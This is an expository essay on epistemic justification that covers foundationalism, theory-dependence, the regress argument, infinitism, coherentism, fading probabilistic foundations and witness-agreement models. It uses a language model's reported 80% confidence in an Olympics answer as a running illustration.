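# Non-inferential justification and reported confidence: foundationalism versus theory-dependence

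## What it means for confidence to be justified

One of the oldest disputes in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, is about where the support for a belief comes from. Most beliefs depend on other beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, a person expects a garbage collection tomorrow because she believes that tomorrow is Tuesday and that the truck comes every Tuesday. Foundationalists hold that support of this kind ends in beliefs that are justified without help from anything else the person is justified in believing. Many of their opponents answer that nothing supports a belief on its own. They think an experience or a feeling of certainty supports a belief only if the person also has reason to accept a background theory, for instance that experiences and feelings of that sort are reliable.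 Philosophers developed the dispute with people in mind, but it now also applies to language models, the AI systems that produce text, because they can state how likely their own answers are to be right.

Suppose someone asks a language model which city hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics, and the model correctly answers "Oslo" and adds that it is 80% sure. The model's record could justify that confidence, if it gets about four in five similar questions right. Its internal state when it answers could also justify it, such as how strongly it favours "Oslo" over other cities. A critic will say that this state justifies the confidence only if there is also reason to think that such states go along with being right, and that this reason must come from the record or something like it. Foundationalists and their opponents disagree about whether the critic is right.

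### What "80% sure" claims

A speaker who says "80% sure" may be making a claim about the Olympics, a claim about themselves, or both. The first claim is that Oslo has a probability of about 0.8 of being the right answer. The second is that the speaker is in a state of confidence of a certain strength.

In ordinary talk people don't distinguish the claim about the speaker from the claim about the answer, but either can be sound without the other. A quiz contestant may truthfully report that she feels 80% confident when her confidence is wishful thinking and she has no good reason for what she says about the answer. A crude program that prints "80% sure" after every answer and happens to get four in five right has no state of confidence to report, yet its users learn something accurate about its answers. The claim about the answer can be checked by looking up who hosted the Games and how often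 such answers are right. Only the claim about the speaker requires finding out what is going on inside the speaker. The claim about Oslo can therefore be assessed even though it is far from obvious that a language model has any state that deserves the name "confidence".

Philosophers represent the strength of a belief as a credence, a number between 0 and 1. A credence of 1 is certainty that a proposition is true, 0 is certainty that it is false, and 0.5 is equal confidence in the proposition and its negation. Much recent work in formal epistemology concerns how evidence constrains credences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on the field. A confidence report is a statement about the speaker's state of belief, so the number reported may not match the speaker's credence.

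Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out right. Suppose the model answers ten questions and attaches "80%" to each. If eight answers are right, the stated probability matches the results. If only five are right, the model looks overconfident, and if all ten are right, it looks underconfident. But ten answers are a small sample. A speaker with an exactly 80% chance of being right on each question, independently of the others, would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and five or fewer about 3% of the time. So seven or nine right answers are no sign of miscalibration, while five are a fairly strong hint of it.

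Calibration is a property of a batch of answers. The Oslo answer is right, but its 80% confidence can be compared with a frequency of correct answers only once someone groups it with other answers. The definition of calibration does not settle whether good calibration over a batch is enough to justify the confidence reported for a single answer.

### Justification

Writers on this subject do not all mean the same thing by "justification". In *Is There Non-Inferential Justification?*, the philosopher James Pryor says that a person has justification to believe a proposition if and only if her position makes it epistemically appropriate for her to believe it, a position in which the proposition is epistemically likely for her to be true. "Epistemically" rules out other kinds of appropriateness, so a belief is not justified merely because it is comforting or profitable. Pryor deliberately makes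 the definition broad, so that anyone who knows something also has justification to believe it.

A belief can be justified in this sense and still be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who had excellent reasons to accept Newtonian physics, although Einstein later showed it to be wrong. A belief can also be true without being justified, as when someone believes that the sky is blue because a horoscope told him so. The fact that Oslo hosted the Games therefore doesn't settle whether the 80% confidence was justified.

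Pryor's definition is about believing or not believing, but it extends naturally to degrees of belief. A credence of 0.8 is justified for someone whose position makes that credence appropriate, rather than one noticeably higher or lower. This is a stricter standard than the one for belief, because a half-remembered newspaper article might make it reasonable to believe that the answer is Oslo without giving any reason to prefer 80% confidence to 95%.

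Having a justification also differs from being able to state it. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, borrows a comparison from the epistemologist Robert Audi: a small child can have a good character without being able to defend it against criticism, and a person can likewise have a justified belief without being able to show that it is justified. A model's 80% confidence may therefore be justified even if the model cannot explain it. A model can also explain a confidence level that isn't justified. This is probably the greater danger with language models, because a fluent explanation produced afterwards may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at the number.

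Epistemologists also distinguish between propositional and doxastic justification. Someone has propositional justification when she has good reason to believe a proposition, whether or not she believes it. She has doxastic justification when she believes it for that reason. A juror who has overwhelming evidence of guilt, but believes the defendant is guilty because she dislikes his face, has propositional justification without doxastic justification. Pryor takes propositional justification to be more basic and confines his argument to it, though the Stanford entry mentions philosophers who instead explain propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification.

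The distinction matters in the Oslo case. Suppose the model has access to its own record on such questions, has answered four in five correctly, and has nothing else to go on. Its evidence then supports a credence of 0.8. But if it prints "80%" only because people who hedge in its training text often write "80%", the number matches that evidence by luck. We could not detect this by testing accuracy, so we would have to find out what causes the model to print one number rather than another.

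### Inferential and immediate justification

Justification is inferential, or mediate, when it rests at least partly on justification for some other proposition; otherwise it is non-inferential, or immediate. These are in substance Pryor's definitions. Malmgren (2018) notes that some writers prefer the terms "basic" and "non-basic", or "foundational" and "derived".

Pryor's example of inferential justification is a driver who looks at the fuel gauge, sees that it reads "E", and has justification to believe that the tank is empty. That justification rests on her justification for believing that the gauge reads "E", and on what she knows about cars. It is inferential even if she does no reasoning and the thought "I'm out of gas" simply strikes her. Pryor also imagines that the driver irrationally suspects she is hallucinating the gauge, and so forms neither belief. She still has justification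 for both, and her justification for believing that the tank is empty still depends on her justification for believing that the gauge reads "E".

Opponents of immediate justification need only claim that perceivers must have justification for a theory of vision, whether or not they believe it. Their view would fail if it required people to silently rehearse the theory when they look at a table, since nobody thinks people do that. Similarly, the fact that a model prints "80%" straight away, with no written reasoning, doesn't show that the number is immediately justified.

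Alston (1983), in *What's Wrong with Immediate Knowledge?*, suggests that if any beliefs are immediately justified, they include beliefs in simple truths such as 2 + 3 = 5 and beliefs about one's own present state, such as "I feel relieved". Asking someone for her evidence that she feels relieved seems out of place. He regards the belief that there is a tree ahead as more controversial, since most adults could give a reason for it if pressed. Alston defines immediate justification negatively, as any justification that does not come from a relation to the same person's other justified beliefs. It could therefore have many sources, including an experience, merely understanding a proposition, or the belief's origin in a normal perceptual process, and discrediting one of them does not discredit the rest.

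According to the Stanford entry, my belief that I believe it is raining depends, in a way, on my belief that it is raining, but not on whether that belief is justified. I could have picked up the belief about the rain from a horoscope and still be justified in believing that I hold it. For this reason many philosophers count such beliefs as foundational. Similarly, the quiz contestant's belief that she is 80% confident may be immediately justified even if her confidence is foolish. So the claim about the speaker is easier for a foundationalist to defend than the claim about Oslo, at least where the speaker is a person, but justifying the first does not justify the second. She might reason that she is 80% confident and that she is usually right when she feels like this, but that second premise is a belief about her own reliability, and justification that depends on it is inferential. For the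 claim about Oslo to be immediately justified, her confidence would have to support it directly, without any premise about that confidence.

### Defeat, and some things immediacy does not require

New information can take justification away, and is then usually called a "defeater". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates the two main kinds. In the first example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that it is one, but the owner then tells her that there are no sheep in the field. She now has a contrary defeater (usually called "rebutting" in the literature), which is a reason to think that her belief is false. In the second, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent tells him that red lamps are shining on them to show up hairline cracks. He now has an undercutting defeater. The widgets' looking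 red is no longer a good reason to think that they are red, though he has learned nothing to suggest that they aren't.

Either kind of challenge could arise for the model's answer that Oslo hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics. A user might paste in a page that names Helsinki as the host of the 1952 Olympics. That is true of the Summer Games, but until the model accounts for the difference, the page is evidence against Oslo. Or the user might show that the model's "80%" answers on sports history have been right no more often than its "50%" ones. This isn't evidence for any other city, but it removes the reason for giving the number any weight, without casting doubt on the claim that the model was in a particular state when it gave that number.

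Immediate justification can be open to defeat in both ways, because "immediate" describes the source of the support, not its strength. Critics have often supposed otherwise, perhaps because Descartes wanted foundations that no one could doubt. Pryor's example is a person's belief about why she did something. She does not ordinarily work out her reasons from evidence, but she can still be wrong, say because she had two motives and acted on the less flattering one. The same belief can also have both immediate and inferential support, as when a friend confirms what she already knew about her motives.

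Hearing about the lamps defeats the factory visitor's justification. It does not follow that, before he heard, his justification rested partly on a justified assumption that the lighting was normal, though it may have. The fact that a piece of information would destroy some support does not show that its absence was providing part of that support. A foundationalist can say that the look of the widgets provided all his justification until he learned about the lamps.

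A person may also need certain beliefs in order to form another belief, even though the earlier beliefs don't justify the new one. A child who had no idea that 1 + 1 = 2 could not be taught that 2 + 3 = 5, and Alston is willing to grant that no one can have a single concept without a whole system of them. But he denies that this makes the justification inferential. A spoken request requires vocal cords, he points out, but they are not part of what justifies the request. Pryor replies similarly to cases in which beliefs alter experience itself. People who believe they are looking at a carrot tend to see it as more orange than they otherwise would. Sunglasses also change how things look, but no one thinks they justify beliefs about what is in view.

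### Strong and weak theory-dependence

Pryor distinguishes several things the slogan "all observation is theory-laden" might mean. It might mean that background beliefs affect what people experience, that people need certain beliefs in order to have the concepts they observe with, or that background beliefs can defeat what experience supports. He accepts the last and does not think the other two threaten his view. He rejects only the claim that experience cannot give even defeasible justification unless a background theory plays a part.

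Two theses remain, weak and strong theory-dependence. Weak theory-dependence is the view that what a state supports varies with background beliefs, whether or not the support rests on them. In *Commutativity or Holism?*, Weisberg calls a thesis of this sort "confirmational holism". It holds that the evidential import of an experience is always sensitive to background assumptions. In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow describes the holist as claiming that beliefs acquired directly from experience can suffer undercutting defeat. Strong theory-dependence is the view that every justification rests partly on justification for some background theory.

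Three visitors to the factory show how weak and strong theory-dependence differ. The first has good reason to think that the lighting is normal, and the red look of the widgets supports his belief that they are red. The second knows about the lamps, so the same look gives that belief almost no support. The support varies with background information, as weak theory-dependence requires, and foundationalists and defenders of strong theory-dependence can agree about both visitors. The third has no evidence about the lighting either way. A foundationalist like Pryor, who thinks that experience can justify belief by itself (a view he calls dogmatism), will say that this visitor is justified in believing that the widgets are red. A defender of strong theory-dependence will say that he is justified only if he has some justification for trusting the lighting and his eyes. But the defender may add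 that nearly everyone has such justification by default, in which case the two sides agree that the third visitor is justified and differ only over why.

A foundationalist can therefore accept weak theory-dependence, except perhaps for the word "always" in Weisberg's formulation. Alston thinks that a few justifications, such as those for "I feel tired now" or 2 + 3 = 5, do not seem open to defeat in the ordinary way, and a foundationalist who agrees will want to exempt them. For perception, and for most of what a confidence report could be about, a foundationalist can accept the weak thesis without giving anything up.

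Alston finds an example of the strong thesis in the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that someone who says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if she also knows that such remarks are reliable signs of green things. On Alston's reading, this rules out immediate knowledge by observation, and one could make the same demand of any other belief. When the model reports 80% confidence, a Sellarsian would ask whether it knows that its percentages are reliable signs of being right.

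Coherentism, a different view from both of these, holds that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together and that none serves as a foundation. A coherentist and a foundationalist can both accept weak theory-dependence, because it makes no claim about what justification rests on. Strong theory-dependence does make such a claim, which is incompatible with foundationalism, but it leaves open what justifies the background theory itself. Mutual support is one answer, and pressing the question leads to the regress argument, the traditional argument for foundations. Coherentists can also treat some beliefs as more basic than others. Pryor allows that a coherentist can do this with the belief about what the fuel gauge reads and the belief that the tank is empty, treating the first as more basic while holding that it rests in turn on reasons to trust one's eyes.

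Pryor's *There Is Immediate Justification* and Comesaña's *There Is No Immediate Justification* (2013) take opposite sides of the central disagreement. Both are chapters in *Contemporary Debates in Epistemology*, edited by Matthias Steup and John Turri.

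## The regress argument and the alternatives to a foundation

If every justification rests partly on justification for a background theory, the theory needs justification too, and so does whatever supports it. Suppose a quiz contestant believes that Oslo hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics because an almanac says so. She trusts the almanac because a librarian recommended it, and she trusts the librarian because his earlier recommendations were good, but her only evidence of that is her memory. It is hard to see where such a series could properly stop, or how it could support anything if it never did.

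In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) quote the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus on the regress problem. He held that anyone defending a claim must give reasons for ever, stop at something he merely assumes, or return to the claim he began with. Sextus concluded that we should suspend judgement. Some centuries earlier, Aristotle had concluded from much the same problem that some knowledge does not depend on proof from anything else. Most later foundationalists have argued as Aristotle did.

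### What it takes to support one belief with another

The argument for foundations needs a principle about inference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on foundationalism, a man predicts that Fred will die soon, on the grounds that Fred has an untreatable cancer. When a friend asks how he knows about the cancer, he says it's just a hunch. His prediction is no better justified than the hunch, even though untreatable cancer is an excellent reason to expect someone's death.

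Now suppose he points instead to the "lifeline" on Fred's palm, which is short. He can see the line perfectly well, so his evidence is not a hunch. But he has no reason to think that lines on the palm have anything to do with length of life, and his prediction again seems unjustified. The two cases suggest the Principle of Inferential Justification. To be justified in believing P on the basis of E, a person must be

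1. justified in believing E, and
2. justified in believing that E makes P probable.

The first clause is widely accepted, but the second, the connection requirement, is not. Suppose palm lines did correlate with length of life, but the man had no evidence of it. His prediction would still seem unjustified. The Stanford entry uses this case to answer the objection that the original prediction fails because palm lines have no real connection with length of life, whatever the man has reason to believe. Someone who expects Fred to die because Fred has drunk hemlock, but has only a hunch that hemlock is poisonous, also seems unjustified.

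Critics of the connection requirement think it confuses two levels. They argue that a person needs evidence about palm lines only to be justified in believing that his prediction is justified, and that we think otherwise because we imagine someone challenging him to defend it. This does not fit the hemlock case very well, since the man's belief looks bad even if nobody challenges him. But the case may not support the full connection requirement. Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, describes a weaker condition, that the person must make the inference competently. He might do this by directly grasping how the evidence bears on the conclusion, or by following a habit of inference that tends to lead from truths to truths. A man acting on a hunch about hemlock presumably does neither, so the weaker condition also explains what is wrong with his belief.

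The connection requirement resembles strong theory-dependence, but it covers only the support that one belief gives another. The palm reader argues from a belief about Fred's hand, so his case doesn't show whether an experience or a feeling of confidence also needs a justified belief about its reliability before it can support anything. The epistemologist Richard Fumerton is sympathetic to the connection requirement but is still a foundationalist.

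### The argument and its missing premise

Hasan's version of the regress argument runs, with small changes, as follows.

1. A justified belief either depends on inference from other beliefs or it does not.
2. If it does, then the chain of reasons behind it ends in an unjustified belief, or never ends, or comes back to the belief it started from, or ends in a belief that is justified without inference.
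3. A chain that ends in an unjustified belief gives no justification.
4. A chain that never ends gives no justification.
5. A chain that comes back to its starting point gives no justification.
6. So every justified belief is either justified without inference or depends in the end on beliefs that are.
7. Some beliefs are justified.
8. So some beliefs are justified without inference.

Hardly anyone thinks that chains of justification can end in unjustified beliefs. Hasan calls that position "garbage foundationalism", and gives the example of someone who believes that aliens have abducted every human over six feet tall and infers that they have abducted him. If he has no justification for the general claim, deducing the conclusion from it does not justify the conclusion. Circular chains don't help either, because inferring P from P is unnecessary for a person who already has justification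 for P and cannot provide it to a person who lacks it. The traditional objection to endless chains is that finite beings cannot complete infinite reasoning.

The first six steps show only that if all justification were inferential, nobody would be justified in believing anything, which a sceptic can accept. To conclude that not all justification is inferential, we must add that some beliefs are justified, in other words that the most radical form of scepticism is false. The Stanford entry points out that such scepticism seems absurd, because if it were true no one could be justified in believing it. But this shows only that a sceptic cannot claim to have justification for his view, not that the view is false. We can still use the extra premise against infinitists and coherentists, who also think that we have plenty of justified beliefs.

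A foundationalist who accepts the connection requirement has more regresses to stop. On this requirement, E supports P only for someone justified in believing that E makes P probable. If that belief rests on a further proposition F, the person must also be justified in believing that F makes it probable that E makes P probable, and so on, with a new chain starting at every step. Foundationalists usually reply that people can sometimes see without inference that one thing makes another probable. Treating the belief about the connection as one more premise would not help, because the person would then be inferring P from E together with that belief, and would need another belief about how this larger set of premises bears on P. This problem goes back to a dialogue by Lewis Carroll.

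Even if every premise is true, the regress argument does not establish which beliefs are foundations. They might include only simple arithmetic and beliefs like "I feel tired". Someone could accept that there are foundations, give up strong theory-dependence as a claim about every justification, and still hold that the look of a table or a feeling of being sure supports nothing without a background theory. The argument also works by elimination, so it fails if endless chains or coherent sets of beliefs can justify. For this reason, Pryor prefers to argue from examples of immediate justification.

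### Infinitism

The philosopher Peter Klein has argued since the late 1990s that a chain of reasons can go on for ever. His view, infinitism, holds that a belief cannot be a reason for itself and that every reason needs a further reason. Most people find each claim plausible separately, and together they imply that the chain of reasons for any belief has no end.

Klein's main argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* presents it, begins with someone who has to defend a belief. He gives a reason, then a reason for that reason, until he reaches one he regards as foundational. His questioner then asks why beliefs of that kind are likely to be true. If he says they are not, or that he has no opinion, relying on one seems arbitrary. If he says they are, he has given another reason, so his supposed foundation was not the end of the chain.

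A foundationalist can reply that having a justification for a belief differs from being able to defend it. Klein's argument concerns a special status, the added justification a belief gains when someone reasons in its favour. A foundationalist can agree that having an answer to "why think that beliefs of that kind are true?" is better than having none, but it doesn't follow that the belief was unjustified before the person had one.

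Infinitists have a reasonable answer to the complaint about finite minds. They require only that infinitely many reasons be available to a person, not that the person go through them all. Hasan gives the example of 1,027,903 – 13 = 1,027,890. Few people have considered this proposition, but most would accept it on reflection without learning anything new, and there are infinitely many propositions like it.

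But endless chains of reasons are too easy to construct. To support any proposition P, we can cite "Q, and if Q then P". To support that, we can cite "R, and if R then (Q, and if Q then P)", and so on. We can construct an equally long chain for not-P by replacing P with not-P throughout. Since the two chains cannot both justify their conclusions, infinitists need a further condition that rules out at least one of them. Klein requires that the reasons be available to the person, who will not normally be disposed to accept the members of both chains. Hasan objects that this adds only more beliefs, or dispositions to believe. If one unsupported belief about aliens gives us no reason to think its consequences true, he doubts that infinitely many such beliefs would give us one.

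A related objection is that inference can pass justification on but cannot create it. Jonathan Dancy explains that inferring A from B and C shows only that A is justified if B and C are, so if all justification is like this, nothing is ever justified unconditionally. Klein thinks justification emerges from the whole chain of reasons rather than being handed down it. This alternative is at least coherent, but it is still largely undeveloped and needs an account of how the whole chain could make its first member more likely to be true.

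### Coherentism

Coherentists also deny that justification has to run in a line from one belief to the next. They need not defend arguing in a circle, and most don't. The regress argument lists ways a chain of reasons could go, but coherentists hold that reasons work as a group and form a chain only in conversation. The introduction to Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation* (2016), a symposium on the philosopher Ted Poston's book of that name, observes that we give our reasons one at a time because we can say only one sentence at a time.

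Suppose I believe that the streets are wet, that the forecast was for rain and that I heard thunder an hour ago. None of these beliefs entails the others, but each makes the others easier to accept. A coherentist therefore sees no need to ask which was justified first. Coherence requires more than consistency, since "5 + 7 = 12" and "apples grow on trees" are consistent only because they are unrelated. But it can't require every belief to entail the rest, or hardly any set would be coherent. Coherentists usually say that coherence increases with the number and strength of the explanatory, inductive and deductive connections among the beliefs.

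A persistent objection to coherentism is that a set of beliefs could be coherent and have nothing to do with the world. Some coherentists reply that our senses cause many of our beliefs, and that these beliefs must fit with the rest. Hasan answers that, on this view, experience causes beliefs but does not justify them. A coherentist may then require people to believe that their perceptual beliefs are generally reliable. Young children probably have no such belief, though we usually think they are justified in believing what they see. The requirement also just adds another belief to the set, so it won't reassure anyone who doubts that coherence makes beliefs likely to be true.

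The objection may prove too much. A brain in a vat with exactly my experiences would be wrong about nearly everything around it, yet many philosophers think its beliefs would be as justified as mine. If they are right, justification does not require the kind of connection to the facts that coherentism lacks. Hasan points out that appearances, like beliefs, can be false, which raises a similar problem for foundationalists who rely on how things appear. This at least makes it harder to use the objection to support a view like Pryor's.

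### Lewis, Reichenbach and endless chains

The argument so far has treated justification as all or nothing, but most reasons only make their conclusions likely. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought this made the need for a foundation more pressing. "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain," he wrote in 1946, repeating a view he had held since 1929. He thought that when we call a proposition probable, we mean that it is probable given some evidence. If that evidence is itself only probable, it must be probable given something else, and Lewis held that the first judgement has no validity unless this series ends in a certainty.

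The German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach disagreed, and the two argued over it for about twenty years. Reichenbach called the demand for certainty "a remnant of rationalism" and thought that probabilities could support one another without resting on anything certain. Lewis was defending a stronger claim than foundationalism needs, since immediately justified beliefs can be uncertain. But any foundationalist would welcome a proof that chains of merely probable reasons justify nothing unless they end.

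Lewis thought he had an argument against an endless chain of reasons. Suppose that a proposition q has a probability of 0.9 given its reason, that reason has a probability of 0.9 given the next, and so on. Lewis multiplied these numbers together. The product is about 0.35 after ten steps and about 0.005 after fifty, and it goes to zero in an endless chain. Lewis concluded that the chain must end in a certainty, because it would be absurd for every proposition to have a probability of zero.

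The multiplication is a mistake because it gives the probability that q and all its reasons are true, and leaves out the cases in which q is true although a reason for it is false. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1948 and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis doubted that the correction would make any difference, and challenged Reichenbach to show that an endless chain could produce a probability other than zero. Reichenbach apparently did not try to do so before he died in 1953.

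Atkinson and Peijnenburg take up the challenge, and one of their examples is about bacteria, which reproduce from a single parent. Suppose that a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.9 if its mother had it and with probability 0.2 if its mother did not. (These numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.) Let q be the proposition that a particular bacterium has the trait, A1 that its mother had it, A2 that its grandmother had it, and so on. Counting both the cases in which the mother had the trait and those in which she didn't,

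P(q) = 0.9 × P(A1) + 0.2 × (1 − P(A1)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(A1).

The same reasoning applies to the mother, so P(A1) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(A2). Putting this into the first equation gives

P(q) = 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7² × P(A2).

If we go back *n* generations in this way, we get

P(q) = 0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.7ⁿ × P(Aₙ).

The only unknown left is P(Aₙ), the probability that the earliest ancestor in the chain had the trait. It cannot be more than 1, and its coefficient, 0.7ⁿ, shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer. The sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − 0.7). So in an endless chain P(q) is 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. In general, if each proposition has probability α when its reason is true and β when its reason is false, the limit is β/(1 − α + β), as long as α is less than 1 and β is more than 0.

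Comparing a ground that is certain with one that is impossible shows how little the end of the chain comes to matter.

| Number of links | P(q) if the ground is certain | P(q) if the ground is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.648 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 0.666 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". After ten links, two people who agree about inheritance but disagree completely about the first ancestor assign q probabilities that differ by less than 0.03. This also helps with the problem of finite minds, since we can stop once we have enough reasons for the accuracy we want. The calculation makes Klein's talk of emergence more definite, because the probability of q comes from the links taken together and the last reason in the chain contributes almost nothing.

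The foundation fades slowly when the links are strong. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, the two conditional probabilities are 0.99 and 0.04, so the probability of q approaches 0.8 as the chain grows. With ten generations in between, q still has a probability of 0.914 if the ground is certain and 0.345 if it is impossible. Most chains of reasons that people produce are much shorter, so the last reason usually matters a great deal.

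In some chains, the foundation's influence on q never disappears, however long the chain. If each proposition is certain when its reason is true and impossible when its reason is false, q is exactly as probable as the ground. The ground also keeps some influence if the links approach this extreme quickly enough as we go back. In one example, the probability of q approaches 3/8 plus half the probability of the ground, so it approaches 7/8 if the ground is certain and 3/8 if the ground is impossible. An endless chain of this kind gives q no definite probability. Atkinson and Peijnenburg regard these chains as exceptional, but they include the chains of strict entailment that philosophers traditionally had in mind, and the old objection still applies to those.

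### Where the conditional probabilities come from

Reichenbach was therefore right that Lewis's argument fails, but it is less clear that the result weakens foundationalism. The 2/3 came entirely from the figures 0.9 and 0.2, and a foundationalist will want to know what justifies those two numbers.

Suppose we are sure of the 0.9, but know only that the probability of inheriting the trait from a mother without it lies between 0.05 and 0.2. The limit is 1/3 if the figure is 0.05 and 2/3 if it is 0.2, so we can say only that the probability of q lies between those values. Adding generations does not narrow this range, because a longer chain removes our uncertainty about the first ancestor but not our uncertainty about how inheritance works.

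Atkinson and Peijnenburg consider how their bacteria example differs from a fairy tale in which a magical power to turn princes into frogs passes from mother to daughter with the same probabilities. They answer that researchers got the figures for the bacteria by observation and experiment, counting how many offspring had the trait. That seems right, but a foundationalist will then ask what justifies the researchers in believing that they counted correctly. They need some justification, because a report that 990 out of 1,000 offspring had the trait is an ordinary statement of fact, the kind that the regress argument is about.

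They also reply that we can treat each conditional probability as a conclusion and support it with a chain of its own, which turns the original chain into a branching network. They show that foundations fade in such networks too, but the network has its own conditional probabilities, and we can ask what justifies those. Their other reply is that a conditional probability differs in kind from a traditional foundation, because it concerns what to expect if something else is the case, whereas a foundation is a claim that something is the case. This is true, but justification for a proposition about a relation, such as "the probability of q given A is 0.9", could still be immediate.

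Atkinson and Peijnenburg largely concede this. They say they do not object to a foundationalism in which conditional probabilities supply the empirical support and a foundation's influence fades as the chain grows longer. William Roche goes further in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, where he argues that their result does not count against foundationalism at all and that foundationalists can accommodate endless chains.

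The result deals with the regress that starts from the first clause of the Principle of Inferential Justification, where we ask for evidence for the evidence, but not with the regress that starts from the connection requirement. The palm reader had no justification for any figure linking the length of a palm line to the length of a life, and he would be no better off with infinitely many links of that kind. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree with two of their critics that someone who can calculate the probability of a chain, but does not understand the propositions in it, has not justified a belief in its conclusion.

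### Agreeing witnesses

We can also test coherentism with probabilities, by asking whether agreement among sources makes their claims more likely to be true. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely at the start. Two witnesses each have a 0.2 chance of being right, and when they are wrong they pick one of the nine wrong answers at random. They are also independent, meaning that if we already know the right answer, learning what one witness says doesn't help us predict what the other will say.

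Both witnesses say "Oslo". If Oslo is right, the chance that both would say so was 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If another city is right, each witness had a chance of 0.8/9, about 0.089, of saying "Oslo" by mistake, and the chance that both would do so was about 0.0079. Summed over the nine other cities, this comes to about 0.071. The ten answers were equally likely at the start, so the probability that Oslo is right is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.071), or 0.36.

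One witness alone would have raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.2. A third who agreed would raise it to 0.56 and a fourth to 0.74. Four people who are each wrong four times out of five can thus make an answer quite likely by agreeing on it, because they would seldom all make the same mistake. Coherentists have this in mind when they say beliefs can support each other without any being secure alone. People use the same reasoning when they ask a language model a question several times and trust the answer more if it keeps coming up.

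Agreement between witnesses raises the probability of an answer only if the witnesses are better than chance. If each is right with probability 0.1, then each is as likely to name any given wrong answer as the right one. When two such witnesses agree, the probability of their answer stays at 0.1, and the same is true of a hundred. If they are right less often than that, their agreement lowers the probability. Independence also matters. Suppose each witness is again right with probability 0.2, but half of the time the second repeats what the first said. Their agreement then raises the probability only to 0.216, compared with 0.2 for the first witness alone.

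Several philosophers have used models like this against coherentism. In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson argues that agreement cannot make reports credible unless each already has some credibility. He also argues that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when other things are equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann reach a similar result about measures of coherence in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Michael Huemer had also used the witness model against coherentism, but in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011) he argues that coherentists can reject the model's assumption of independence.

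Huemer has a point, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose that the two witnesses are either both experts, who always give the right answer, or both liars, who each pick a wrong answer at random. The chance that they are experts is 0.1. Each witness is then right one time in ten, so one report of "Oslo" leaves its probability at 0.1, as before. Now suppose that both say "Oslo". If Oslo is right, the probability that they both say so is 0.1, the chance that they are experts. If another city is right, they both say "Oslo" only if they are liars who happened to pick it, and the probabilities of this for the nine other cities also add up to 0.1. The two reports together therefore raise the probability of Oslo to 0.5, although either one alone would have left it at 0.1.

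So agreement can sometimes do more than amplify credibility that each report already had. But we had to assume a 0.1 chance that both witnesses were experts. If we had been certain that they were liars, their agreement would have shown that Oslo was wrong. Even in the case most favourable to coherentism, the force of the agreement depends on some prior opinion about the sources, and a critic can ask what justifies that opinion.

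### Poston's defence

According to the Syndicate symposium, Poston, a coherentist, grants the main lesson of the witness models, that coherence cannot raise the probability of a belief unless the material it works on has some probability to start with. He gets that starting probability from conservatism, the view that merely believing a proposition gives it some merit if the believer has no evidence either way. Much of the rest of a belief's justification comes from explanation. A person has justification to believe a proposition if it belongs to a good enough explanatory system, one that beats its relevant competitors on simplicity, explanatory power and how little it disturbs what she already believes.

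The no-evidence condition is meant to avoid some awkward cases. A scientist might believe a theory because it fits the data, then discover that a rival theory fits them equally well. She shouldn't go on preferring her theory just because she already believes it. Poston can agree, since she has evidence for both theories and so the condition isn't met. His conservatism applies to beliefs so basic that any evidence for them would beg the question, such as the belief that memory is reliable.

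Ian Schnee replies in the symposium that this restriction looks like a device for avoiding counterexamples. He adds that someone who has no evidence for or against a proposition has none for or against its negation either. A mere belief that memory is unreliable would then seem to start with as much merit as our belief that it is reliable. Another contributor, Georgi Gardiner, objects that a mere belief could be justified but lose its justification once a little evidence about it turned up.

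Poston's view also may not differ much from foundationalism. If believing that memory is reliable gives that proposition some merit, and the merit does not come from any other justified belief, then the merit looks like a small amount of immediate justification. Poston would still disagree with Pryor about its source, since Poston thinks it comes from the belief itself and Pryor would say it comes from an experience. Poston also thinks that a proposition can serve as a reason only in relation to a background of other beliefs, which Pryor denies.

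Thomas Dabay's objection in the same symposium concerns two people whose explanatory systems are both reasonably good but rest on different basic beliefs of this kind. Poston can reassert part of his own system, which seems dogmatic. He can admit that neither system is better, which is a kind of scepticism. Or he can say that something besides belief favours one of them, but then conservatism is no longer what justifies preferring it. Someone who takes this option might well appeal to experience.

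## States said to justify belief without further support

Pryor's argument for immediate justification starts with examples, such as a person's beliefs that she feels tired, that she has a headache, that she intends to get a glass of water, and that black is not white. It is hard to name a further proposition on which her justification for any of these beliefs depends. If a friend asked for her evidence that she has a headache, she could do little more than repeat that her head hurts. Strong theory-dependence is a claim about every justification, so one good example would refute it.

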